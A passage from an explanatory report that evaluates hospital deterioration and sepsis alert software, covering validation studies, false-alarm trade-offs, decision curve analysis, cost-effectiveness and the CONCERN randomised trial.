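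Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. When the researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version's AUROCs were 0.80 to 0.90. So it predicts some sepsis that staff have not yet noticed, while the Michigan data gave no reason to believe that the first version did. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version as of August 2025.

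False alarms remain common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%, although patients who arrive with sepsis need a diagnosis more than a prediction.

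### Counting patients or counting alerts

The same predictions can look excellent or poor depending on how researchers count them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence staff, and the hospitals had not tuned it.

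One study first gave each hospitalisation a single sepsis prediction score, as most studies do. For patients without sepsis, this was the highest score of the whole stay, and for patients with sepsis, it was the highest in the eight hours before onset. The AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one. When the study instead checked each hour's prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUROC fell to 0.62, and about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

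The first method overstates the software's accuracy. For patients who develop sepsis, it counts only the last eight hours beforehand, so it ignores a false alert two days earlier. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for false alerts about them. The second method is closer to a nurse's experience of the alerts, but it may understate accuracy. Most sepsis began in the first 12 hours, and calculating a separate AUROC for each hour leaves out a model's ability to recognise that early hours are riskier. Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions without separating the hours and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85, though their hospitals had also tuned the model.

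Hospitals often silence repeat alerts so that staff have fewer to handle. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, little better than guessing. They suspect that an early false alert often silenced a later correct one.

### Bad, late and missing readings

Some errors start with a false reading. Developers can make software ignore impossible values, as eCART's did, but many false readings are plausible. Suppose a slipped cuff gives a systolic pressure of 78 in a patient whose true pressure is 118, and the nurse repeats the measurement and gets 118. NEWS then returns to its previous score. But the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours is among eCART's most heavily weighted inputs, so the false 78 could keep its score up until the next day unless somebody deletes the reading. The same input helps eCART detect patients whose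 pressure really did dip and recover, so its designers would be reluctant to remove it.

Late entries cause a different error. A nurse who takes vital signs at 2 pm and enters them at 3 may record them under 2 pm. A researcher who later recalculates the score will see the reading at 2 pm, but the live software didn't have it until 3. Churpek and colleagues name backdating and later corrections as possible reasons why their live scores were slightly less accurate than recalculated ones. A study that relies only on stored records can't detect this loss of accuracy.

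Missing readings may matter more. The highest recent breathing rate is eCART's most important input, and the largest of the three health systems in that study appeared to record breathing rates less often than the others. eCART's AUROC on past admissions was 0.807 in that health system, compared with 0.861 and 0.872 in the other two. An older, simpler version of eCART scored slightly higher there, at 0.812. NEWS also did worst there, so the patients may have been harder to predict for other reasons. Missing data also does not always lead to low accuracy, since another of the three health systems was often missing blood cell counts and eCART still scored 0.861 there.

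Delays in laboratory results can make a model less accurate, even if the results themselves are the same. The second Epic sepsis model needs a blood count for its first-hour scores, so a hospital that moved its laboratory off site and got results an hour later would have to wait longer for reliable scores.

### When the patients change

A model fitted to one group of patients may behave differently with another. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first Epic model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before the hospitals' first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

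Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which alone would raise the share of patients with an alert. But having fewer healthy patients can't add alerts, so the 43% rise in the number of alerts must have come from new patients or from existing patients getting worse. The researchers did not check how many of the alerts were right. Many of these patients were in real danger from a virus, but hospitals' sepsis procedures are usually meant for bacterial infections.

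The same problem can arise when a model is used at another hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model, tested at nine hospitals, did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The second version also had its lowest AUROCs at the two sites that were purely specialist referral hospitals. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a larger share of alerts is correct among sicker patients if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. These findings suggest that they may not, so the gain may be smaller.

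### Labels that record treatment

To fit a model, developers need past cases labelled as deteriorating or not. Hospitals rarely record when a patient began to deteriorate, so developers often base the labels on what staff recorded doing in response.

Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis, requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. When researchers work from stored records, they usually infer suspicion from an order for a culture together with antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated is therefore counted as not having had it. If the software flagged that patient, the alert is counted as a false alarm, although it was the most valuable kind of alert the software could give.

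The timing of the label can also be wrong. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicted Sepsis-3 four hours ahead would seem successful when scored against that label, but its alert would come three hours after the average time these clinicians chose.

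Newer and more complex models have the same problem. *MultiCardioNet* (Jandoubi and Akhloufi, 2026) combined vital signs, laboratory results and radiology reports to predict which intensive care patients would die early or start on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It excluded discharge summaries, which would have revealed the outcome, and reached an AUROC of 0.90. But doctors decide when to start a vasopressor. If one doctor starts it at a blood pressure of 65 and another waits until 55, two equally ill patients can get opposite labels, and the model learns local habits along with physiology.

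Transfer to intensive care, the main outcome in the eCART studies, has the same weakness. It may depend on whether a bed is free, and Churpek and colleagues could not tell expected transfers from unexpected ones.

### What the record leaves out or distorts

The woman in the earlier example might develop severe pain and a rigid abdomen two days after her bowel surgery. A surgeon would suspect a leak from the bowel, but NEWS gives no points for pain, and a trained model can take pain into account only if somebody records it in a field the model uses. This may partly explain why the interns and the Rothman Index flagged such different patients. Edelson and colleagues also could not say how many of the patients flagged by the six scores were already worrying the staff.

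Error rates can also differ between groups of patients. In the Boston study, the Epic sepsis model, using a single threshold, caught 35% of cases in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. But it also flagged 32% of the older patients who did not have sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. The 35% is a rough estimate because there were only 54 cases in the younger group. Accuracy was similar across racial groups in the Boston study, and eCART's AUROC was almost the same for Black patients (0.831) as for white patients (0.833).

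These similar figures don't rule out bias in the data the software receives. Pulse oximeters shine light through the finger and tend to overestimate oxygen saturation in people with dark skin. Suppose the woman's true saturation is 91% and the sensor shows 94%. She gets one NEWS point instead of three, so her total is 6 when it should be 8, and nobody calls the emergency team. A trained model receives the same 94%, and so do her doctors, who may be slower to move her to intensive care. If they never move her and she survives, the record will show that she did not deteriorate, and the low score will count as correct. Comparing accuracy across races can't reveal an error that affects both the prediction and the outcome it is tested against.

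### Failures that affect every patient at once

The errors described so far mostly affect one patient at a time, or one group more than another. Software can also fail for a whole hospital at once, and an average error rate doesn't show the difference. If 400 patients have sensors that each fail 1% of the time, independently, then about four patients have no working sensor at any moment, and nurses can replace four sensors. If the sensors are perfect but a faulty software update stops the monitoring of all 400 patients for 1% of the year, or about three and a half days, the average is still four unmonitored patients, but no ward has enough staff to replace continuous monitoring for everyone overnight.

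Nurses usually make mistakes independently. One nurse who miscounts a patient's breaths does not cause the nurse on the next ward to do the same. A bad hospital policy or a model of blood pressure cuff that reads too high can lead many nurses to make the same error, but software makes shared errors much easier to produce.

Such a failure can happen without a crash. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second Epic model, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory, in Georgia, needed one of 37. If an update replaced Michigan's setting with Emory's, the software would keep producing scores every 15 minutes but miss many more cases on every ward. A change of units could do similar damage. For creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, a result of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre is the same as 88 micromoles per litre. If the laboratory switched from milligrams to micromoles and nobody adjusted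 the software, every patient might appear to have kidney failure. If the software discarded the new values as impossible, it would lose a sign of kidney failure in the patients who had it.

Staff notice when a system sends far too many alerts, as they did at Michigan in 2020. A fault that stops alerts is harder to notice, because a day with few alerts looks much like a day when patients are doing well. Counting alerts would catch the larger failures of both kinds. In the 24 hospitals that Wong, Cao and colleagues studied, 9 or 10% of patients had an alert each day for eight weeks before COVID-19 arrived. The share rose to 15% in the second week after the first case and 21% in the third. A sudden drop to, say, 2% would have been just as easy to see, provided that someone was checking the count.

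## How is the harm of a false alarm weighed against the harm of a miss?

To decide whether the software is worth having, a hospital needs to know how bad each false alarm and each miss is, as well as how many of each to expect. Ten false alarms may be acceptable for finding one internal bleed early if each takes two minutes of a nurse's time, but may not be if each takes the rapid response team away from another patient.

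A false alarm takes a minute of staff time if someone only has to dismiss a message, and half an hour or more if a team comes to the bedside. It can lead to blood tests, scans, fluids or antibiotics that the patient doesn't need and that carry their own risks. At night it may wake the patient and everyone else in the room. It also makes staff a little slower to respond to the next alarm. *MEWS++*, which describes a trained successor to one of the older points scores, attributes many false alarms to designers setting thresholds to catch as many events as possible.

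A miss delays treatment, which does harm only if earlier treatment would have helped. A bleeding patient may lose the hours in which a surgeon could have stopped the bleeding. But a miss does no harm if doctors were already giving the right treatment, or if no treatment could have slowed the illness. So a simple count of misses overstates the harm they do. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, a study of NEWS, applies the same test to alerts: an alert is useful only if it adds something staff can't already see and they can act on it.

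The two errors also tend to hurt different people. Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* that a miss puts the missed patient at risk, while a false alarm harms other patients by delaying their care. They were writing about emergency departments, but the point largely holds on wards too. A patient who thought only of himself might want the team called at the slightest sign of trouble, because other patients would do most of the waiting. So a hospital can't set its alert threshold by individual patients' preferences alone.

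### The threshold probability

The usual method for weighing the two errors comes from *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006). Doctors first state how likely the event would have to be before they would act. A doctor who would act on a 2% chance must think a miss is much worse, compared with a false alarm, than one who would wait for 20% does.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the algebra. Let *G* be the gain from acting on a patient who is deteriorating, and *H* the harm from acting on one who isn't. If a patient's chance of deteriorating is *r*, acting is worthwhile when *r* × *G* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *H*. The threshold probability, *p*, is the chance at which the two are equal:

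p / (1 − p) = H / G

The hospital chooses *p*, the lowest chance of deterioration at which it would want staff to act. (In the earlier formula for positive predictive value, *p* was the share of patients who deteriorate.) A threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a hospital that chooses it is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer.

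By the same arithmetic, Kaiser Permanente's threshold of 8% implies that one true alert is worth 11.5 false ones. A remote nurse reads the record first, so many of the false alarms take up only some of one person's time. The ratio might be too high if every alert brought a whole team to the bedside. If the hospital removed that nurse and sent the same alerts straight to the team, each false alarm would do more harm. The hospital should then raise the threshold and accept more misses, unless skipping the review saved enough time to make each true alert more valuable as well.

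This reasoning works only if the software's score is a probability. An Epic Deterioration Index of 41 doesn't mean a 41% chance of deterioration, since only 6.3% of alerts at that threshold were right at Yale. A hospital that uses such a score has to work out from its own records how often alerts at each threshold are right.

The value of *G* depends on how well treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of users. It's worth taking only for people with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. On a ward, if early treatment did half as much good as doctors had assumed, the odds at the threshold should double, which would move a threshold of 8% to about 15%. So a hospital needs some idea of how much its response to an alert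 helps before it can choose a sensible threshold.

Once the hospital has chosen *p*, it can combine true and false alerts into one figure, the net benefit:

NB = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alarms and N the number of patients or patient-days. The last fraction converts false alarms into the number of true alerts that would cancel them out. A net benefit of 0.007 is equivalent to seven true alerts per 1,000 patient-days with no false alarms. The formula has no separate term for misses because each miss already lowers TP by one. A system that never alerts anyone has a net benefit of zero, so a negative figure means staff would do better to ignore the alerts.

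### A worked comparison with current practice

In an invented example, 20 patients deteriorate over 1,000 patient-days. Current practice catches 10 of them in time and produces 60 false calls to the rapid response team. A new system would catch 14 and produce 150 false calls.

The system catches four more patients but makes 90 more false calls, so it is better only if the benefit of one more timely catch outweighs the harm of 22.5 false calls (90 ÷ 4). That corresponds to a threshold probability below about 4.3%. The last two columns of this table give the net benefit per 1,000 patient-days.

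| One timely catch is worth | Threshold probability | Current practice | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 false calls | 10% | 3.3 | −2.7 |
| 19 false calls | 5% | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 22.5 false calls | 4.3% | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 49 false calls | 2% | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| 99 false calls | 1% | 9.4 | 12.5 |

The usual measures of accuracy can't settle how to weigh these harms. In the invented example, the system has higher sensitivity (70% against 50%), but current practice has higher positive predictive value (14% against 9%). Jandoubi and Akhloufi cite a review by Linnen and colleagues, in which staff had to assess 4.9 patients for each deterioration found with statistical models, compared with 7.1 for points scores. In the example, the same ratio is 7 for current practice and 11.7 for the system. These averages can hide how many more calls are needed to find each additional patient. The system makes 94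 more calls than current practice to find four more patients, or 23.5 calls for each.

The example also assumes that the system replaces the way staff call the team now, but most hospitals add software to what nurses already do. Suppose the nurses keep making their own calls, none of their false calls coincides with one of the software's, and the software's 14 catches include all 10 of theirs. The hospital then gets four more catches and 150 more false calls, or 37.5 false calls for each additional catch. If the nurses and the software had only seven catches in common, together they would find 17 patients, and the ratio would fall to about 21 false calls for each additional catch. Software that finds different patients from the ones nurses worry about can therefore be more useful than slightly better software that finds the same ones. The interns and the Rothman Index mostly flagged different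 patients, which suggests that this can happen in practice.

Monitoring may also bother patients who never have an alert, for example if the system needs a wearable sensor that itches or disturbs sleep. Vickers and colleagues account for this by asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one true case. If a doctor would accept at most 1,000 patient-days of sensor use to find one, the hospital should subtract one catch from the system's total. The system's advantage would then fall from four catches to three, and the number of false calls per additional catch would rise from 22.5 to 30.

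### Tired staff and busy teams

In the example so far, staff respond equally well to every true alert. If alarm fatigue meant that they responded in time to only 80% of the system's true alerts, its 14 catches would fall to 11.2. The system would then catch only 1.2 more patients than current practice for the same 90 extra false calls, so each additional catch would have to be worth more than 75 false calls, instead of 22.5, for the system to be better. If staff responded in time to less than about 71% of true alerts (10 ÷ 14), the system would catch fewer patients than current practice and raise more false calls, so it would be worse however the two errors were weighed.

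The figure of 75 may be too pessimistic, because tired staff presumably ignore some false alerts too. If they ignored a fifth of the false alerts, only 120 false calls would take up the team's time, and there would be 50 false calls for each additional catch. But even an alert that nobody answers interrupts somebody, and fatigue from the new system could also slow the response to older alarms that had worked well. A hospital that allows for fatigue in this way would count the same harm twice if it also included fatigue in the exchange rate.

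The team can also run out of time, even if its members stay alert. Suppose the hospital has 250 ward patients, or 1,000 patient-days every four days. Current practice calls the team about 17 times a day, and the system would call it 41 times. If the team can make only 25 visits a day and sees patients in the order of the alerts, it will reach about 61% of them, including 8 or 9 of the 14 who are really deteriorating. Current practice caught 10, so the more sensitive system would make care worse even if it made only the errors the hospital knew about when it bought the system.

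Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the benefit that remains after such limits the "realized net benefit". They show how much benefit a hypothetical model for intensive care admission loses when only three beds are free. The hospital can recover some of it by converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients, but each false alarm then does more harm because it takes up a surgical bed. Hospitals can do this calculation before they switch a system on. On a ward, the equivalent might be to borrow a doctor from another ward only for patients with the highest scores.

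The team could also visit the patients with the highest scores first. That would help if higher scores meant higher risk and the sickest patients gained the most from a visit. Otherwise, the hospital would do better to raise the threshold until the team could respond to every alert. The threshold would then depend on the size of the team, regardless of how harmful anyone thought a miss was.

### When equal counts hide unequal harm

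Two systems could each catch 14 patients, miss six and raise 150 false alarms, and one could still be much more dangerous. One system's six missed patients might all have gone to intensive care a few hours late and recovered, while the other's might all have died on the ward. The Yale comparison of six scores would not separate these two cases, because Edelson and colleagues counted a death on the ward and a transfer to intensive care as the same event. That is common in such studies, partly because deaths alone are rare.

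The value of a catch also depends on how early the alert comes. A hospital might count any alert at least 30 minutes before the event as one catch. But for a patient with slowly worsening pneumonia, an alert ten hours ahead allows tests, a change of antibiotic and a planned move to a safer bed, while an alert 30 minutes ahead allows little more than a hurried transfer. Still, an earlier alert isn't always better, because if the patient still looks well, staff may find nothing to treat and trust the next alert less.

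Who the missed patients are also matters. In Boston, the second version of the Epic sepsis model caught a much smaller share of cases in the youngest patients than in the oldest, who also had far more of the false alarms. A young patient usually has more years to lose, but weighting each miss by the years at stake would treat misses in older patients as less important, which many people would find unacceptable. One alternative is to report sensitivity for each age group, so that the people who choose the threshold can see the trade-offs.

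False alarms vary just as much in the harm they cause. One may lead only to a nurse glancing at the patient, and another to a week of unnecessary antibiotics. If staff record what they did after each alert, the hospital can weight these two outcomes differently. The net benefit formula gives every false alarm the same weight, so it suits a hospital where most false alarms have similar consequences. Otherwise, it's safer to calculate net benefit separately for each kind of response.

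### Compared with what?

The example compared the system with current practice. People disagree about whether that is the right comparison, and the choice can reverse the result.

Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues argue that "in an already risky world", a hospital should judge a new tool's risks in proportion to its benefits and against the risks patients already face. Their example is SERP, a points score that estimates the risk of death for patients arriving at emergency departments in Singapore. Triage nurses there already make mistakes as they work under pressure in crowded, noisy rooms with an imperfect scale. Delay therefore does harm too, because these mistakes continue while everyone waits for better evidence. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues see no reason to hold a tool to a stricter standard just because it uses AI.

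The plan for SERP illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and misses. In one version, the score could move a patient one category up or down in the queue. In a more cautious version, it could only move patients up, so it would never send a sick patient further back. But the cautious version put more people in the most urgent category, where they competed for the same beds and staff. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues prefer the version that moves patients both ways, accepting that some patients will wrongly move down. On past data, that version also predicted deaths within 30 days slightly better than the cautious one, with an AUROC of 0.828 compared with 0.812. The existing scale alone scored 0.722.

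Most ward alert systems are like the cautious version because they only add calls, so the lesson about crowding applies to them too. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues also fear that a false prediction of death could come true if staff withheld scarce treatment from a patient who seemed unlikely to survive. This concern mostly doesn't apply to ward alerts, because they normally bring more care.

The paper infers that a wrong score would do little harm because nurses would still use the existing scale and make the final decision. This argument is weaker for wards where the hospital sends alerts straight to the team, because no nurse checks the score before the call. If the hospital has also cut back its rounds because it relies on the software, nurses have less to rely on when the software fails everywhere at once. A finding that the software is no worse than current practice on average would then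 be a poor guide to the harm from such a failure. The comparison also doesn't settle whether harm that a hospital causes by installing software should count for more than harm it allows to continue.

Software also looks better when it is compared with current practice on a badly run ward, which is the best argument for an absolute safety standard that every system has to meet wherever it is used. Suppose a regulator required any system to catch at least 80% of deteriorations. The invented system would fail because it catches only 70%. If the rule covered only new software, the ward would keep its current practice, which catches 50%, and would miss four more deteriorating patients per 1,000 patient-days than it would with the software. A system could also meet a standard for sensitivity alone by calling the team to every patient, which would make it useless. A regulator could add a limit on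 false alarms, but setting that limit would still mean choosing an exchange rate between false alarms and misses.

An absolute standard makes more sense for failures that don't show up in an average. A regulator could require that no fault leave a whole ward unmonitored for more than 15 minutes without a warning to staff. That rule can be reasonable even if current practice already meets it.

A hospital about to spend money can also compare the system with the best alternative actually available to it. Suppose it could instead improve its alarm settings and get nurses to record complete vital signs, and that this would catch 12 patients with 70 false calls. These figures are also invented. The last column uses an exchange rate of 30 false calls for one timely catch.

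| Option | Caught in time (of 20) | False calls | Net benefit per 1,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 10 | 60 | 8.0 |
| Complete readings and better alarm settings | 12 | 70 | 9.7 |
| New system | 14 | 150 | 9.0 |

The system performs better than current practice but worse than the cheaper improvement. It would be the best of the three only if the benefit of one timely catch outweighed the harm of 40 false calls. Otherwise, the hospital would be right not to buy it, even if the vendor truthfully said it was better than current practice.

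Hospitals could instead employ more nurses. In *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, Saville, Jones and colleagues (2025) linked daily staffing to the records of 626,313 patients in four English hospital groups. They counted a ward as understaffed on days when its nursing hours per patient were below that ward's own average. Each day a patient spent on a ward understaffed by registered nurses, during the first five days of their stay, was associated with an 8% higher risk of death. The researchers estimated that ending understaffing by both registered nurses and support staff would cost £197 per admission and would have avoided 6,527 of the 31,885 deaths. That is £2,778 for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health or its equivalent. When they included the savings from shorter stays, they estimated that the extra staff would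 save more money than they cost.

An association between staffing and deaths, even adjusted for how ill the patients were, may not justify attributing a fifth of all deaths to staffing. On days with too few nurses, the hospital may also be full and its doctors overstretched, which more nurses wouldn't fix. Hospitals may also struggle to fill the posts. Saville and colleagues report 43,339 registered nurse vacancies in England. They estimate that using agency nurses instead of permanent ones would save 62% fewer lives and cost £7,320 to £14,639 per QALY. A hospital that can't recruit permanent nurses learns little about what to do this year by comparing software with an ideally staffed ward.

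It still seems right to compare a purchase with the best feasible alternative, because that alternative is current practice when nothing else can be done. But anyone can defeat a proposal by naming an alternative that will never be put in place. Whoever suggests an alternative should therefore have to say what it would cost, who would do the work and when it would start.

### What published studies have weighed

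A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so readers who weigh false alarms against misses differently can each use the threshold that fits their view. Several studies of early warning scores, mostly from emergency departments, include such a curve. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* describes a score that adjusts for age and sex. In a population with about 24 deaths per 1,000 patients and at a threshold of 5%, it would identify 15% more of the patients who died than NEWS would, without more false positives.

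*Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* makes a more useful comparison, between scores and clinicians' judgment. Clinical judgment and the ViEWS score had similar net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, while two other scores, MEWS and REMS, had less over most of that range. Software that only matched ViEWS would have offered those clinicians little unless it saved time or found patients they had missed. There is less evidence from the wards. *Carbon dioxide combining power as a predictor of unplanned ICU transfer* found that MEWS had hardly more net benefit than treating nobody. But the study followed only 101 patients, 24 of whom died, and the outcome it predicted was death in intensive care rather than deterioration on the ward.

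These curves show the consequences of an exchange rate, but not which rate is right. The study of the International Early Warning Score treats thresholds from 1% to 15% as relevant, so a true alert could be worth anywhere from about 6 to 99 false ones. In the worked example, the better option changes between the system and current practice at 4.3%, well inside that range. A decision curve for that hospital would show the two lines crossing there, and the staff would still have to choose an exchange rate.

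A cost-effectiveness study could in principle measure both harms in the same units. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* (Holmes, Williams and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a Philips system on two wards of a British hospital. The system calculated early warning scores automatically and notified staff, and about 12% of patients also wore a wireless sensor. The equipment cost about £20 per patient, compared with £1.52 for ordinary monitors. The researchers compared 3,787 patients from before and after the system's introduction and projected the results over a lifetime. They estimated that the system gained each patient an average of 0.0287 QALYs, or about ten days in full health, and saved £55. They also estimated an 81% chance that it was cost-effective if the health service would pay £20,000 for a QALY.

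The estimate is less certain than that percentage suggests. The plausible range for the health effect ran from a loss of 0.049 QALYs to a gain of 0.110, and for cost from a saving of £309 to an extra £209. Philips employees co-wrote the paper. More importantly for comparing errors, the model included the cost of equipment, hospital stays and serious events but had no entry for false alarms. It assumed staffing stayed the same and put no price on the time nurses gained or lost. If the alerts took nurses away from other work on those two wards, the results would include any deaths or emergencies this caused there, but not the extra work itself.

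Among patients who already had a NEWS of 6 or more on admission, the system saved money but gave slightly worse results than ordinary monitoring, and it was not cost-effective. Saville and colleagues similarly found that extra nursing for the most acutely ill patients cost more than three times as much per QALY as extra nursing for everyone. They suggest that the sickest patients may have less to gain from early treatment. Another possible reason for the Philips result is that staff were already watching those patients closely. Neither result is strong enough to set policy, but both suggest that alerts may not always help the highest-risk patients most.

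A rough calculation shows which missing figures matter most. Suppose a false call uses £50 of staff time, which is also an invented figure. The worked example has 22.5 false calls for each additional catch, so each additional catch costs £1,125. At £20,000 per QALY, that is worth paying if the catch gains the patient about 0.056 QALYs, or three weeks in full health. Saville and colleagues estimate that a patient saved from death gains 6.82 QALYs on average. The staff time would then be justified if about one in 120 additional catches saved a life. If fatigue raised the number of false calls per additional catch to 75, one in 36 would have to save a life. For patients over 80, who have fewer years to gain, the figures would be roughly one in 60 and one in 18.

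So staff time alone is unlikely to make such a system do more harm than good, unless its extra detections hardly ever change what happens to the patient. An accuracy study can't show how often they do, and neither Holmes and colleagues nor the decision-curve studies estimate it. They also don't measure how much harm comes from the tests and drugs that follow a false alarm, how lost sleep affects recovery, or how many patients on other wards wait longer because the team is busy. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy for breast cancer, calls the gain and loss behind an exchange rate impossible to measure in most applications. That is too pessimistic for hospital alerts, since a hospital could time its team's visits and record the treatments that follow. The gain from an earlier response is much harder to measure, because nobody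 sees what would have happened to the same patient without the alert. A trial that compares deaths among all patients with and without the system can avoid setting an exchange rate, because deaths from either error count towards the same total, provided that the trial also includes patients on the wards the team was called away from.

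## Do patients fare better when monitoring is automated?

Several research teams have compared patients' outcomes with and without automated monitoring. The results are hard to interpret because a hospital rarely changes only its software. It may also train its nurses and enlarge its response team in the same year, and either could save lives. Random assignment solves this problem if only one group gets the software and everything else is the same for both. Researchers usually assign whole wards rather than individual patients, in what is called a cluster-randomised trial, because a nurse who has learned to take alerts seriously for one patient will do the same for others.

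### The CONCERN trial

The most striking randomised result comes from CONCERN, an early warning system that shows a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly chose which of 74 general wards and intensive care units would see the icon. The units were in four hospitals belonging to two health systems in the north-eastern United States. Each health system took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022, and Nature Medicine published the trial in 2025. Staff in both groups followed their hospital's existing rules on when to call for help, and they were not required to respond to a red icon.

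The table shows how often each event was the first bad event of a patient's stay. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events happen in two groups. A ratio of 0.644 for death means that, at any given point in their stay, patients in the CONCERN units died at about 64% of the rate of patients in the other units.

| First bad event | CONCERN units (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
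|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (5.5 per 1,000) | 265 (9.5 per 1,000) | 0.644 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (15.3 per 1,000) | 377 (13.5 per 1,000) | 1.249 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (44.2 per 1,000) | 1,578 (56.6 per 1,000) | 0.925 |

This is where the often quoted 35.6% lower risk of death comes from. NEJM Clinician puts it in absolute terms as one fewer death for every 250 patients. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. Patients in the CONCERN units stayed an average of 158 hours instead of 173, which is 8.6% less. (The abstract says 11.2%, which does not match the paper's own figures.)

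Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter. In their 2021 protocol, published while the trial was still running, Rossetti and colleagues had listed these transfers among the bad outcomes they hoped to reduce. They later described an early transfer as a chance to treat the patient in time. That explanation is reasonable, since deaths fell while transfers rose, but they offered it after seeing the result.

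The extra transfers also affect the count of deaths, because if a patient moved unexpectedly to intensive care and later died there, the analysis recorded only the transfer. The hazard ratios imply that the CONCERN units had roughly 100 fewer deaths than expected and roughly 100 more unplanned transfers. The omitted deaths could explain the whole difference only if nearly all of those extra patients died, which is very unlikely. But if a quarter of them died, the icon prevented about 75 deaths rather than 100. Sepsis has the opposite effect, because the CONCERN units had fewer cases, so the analysis probably left out fewer deaths that followed sepsis there.

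Do-not-resuscitate orders may also have distorted the results. The researchers excluded patients who had such an order before any of the events they were counting. If a red icon led a doctor to discuss resuscitation with a dying patient, and the patient refused it, that death would not be counted in the CONCERN group.

By chance, the usual-care group also had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only nine. Patients in intensive care are more likely to die, so the usual-care group would probably have had more deaths even if the icon had no effect. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for time in intensive care, which may be why their adjusted reduction of 36% is smaller than the raw reduction of 42%. They also adjusted for age and chronic illness, but not for how acutely ill patients were when they arrived.

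Even so, the margin of error for the hazard ratio (0.532 to 0.778) is far enough below 1 that chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The direction of the result seems more certain than its size, because a fall of a third is a lot to expect from an icon that nobody had to act on. It would be unwise to plan around that figure before someone repeats the trial elsewhere.

### What CONCERN needs from nurses

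The trial does not support replacing nurses' attention with software, because CONCERN's score depends on how closely nurses watch each patient. Rossetti and colleagues describe a nurse who notices that a patient has gone pale or that their blood pressure recovers more slowly after they are turned in bed. The icon shows her worry to doctors who haven't read her notes, even if the vital signs still look acceptable.

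In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs". Fewer nursing rounds would make the score less reliable, and automatic measurement might too. If a wearable sensor records a reading every minute for every patient, the number of readings no longer shows which patients a nurse is worried about, unless the software can separate the nurse's entries from the sensor's.

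The trial took place during the pandemic, when many hospitals were short of staff, so CONCERN doesn't appear to need ideal staffing. But both groups worked under those conditions, and no units were assigned fewer nurses, so the trial can't show how far a hospital could reduce nursing before the score stopped working.

### Continuous measurement

Khanna and colleagues tested a different kind of automation: a device measured vital signs continuously, but no AI interpreted them. Patients on two surgical wards at a North Carolina hospital wore a wrist monitor and also had their vital signs taken every four hours. On one ward, nurses could see the monitor's readings and received alerts on their phones. On the other, the researchers covered the screens and turned off all but the most extreme alerts. The wards swapped arrangements roughly every four weeks for a year.

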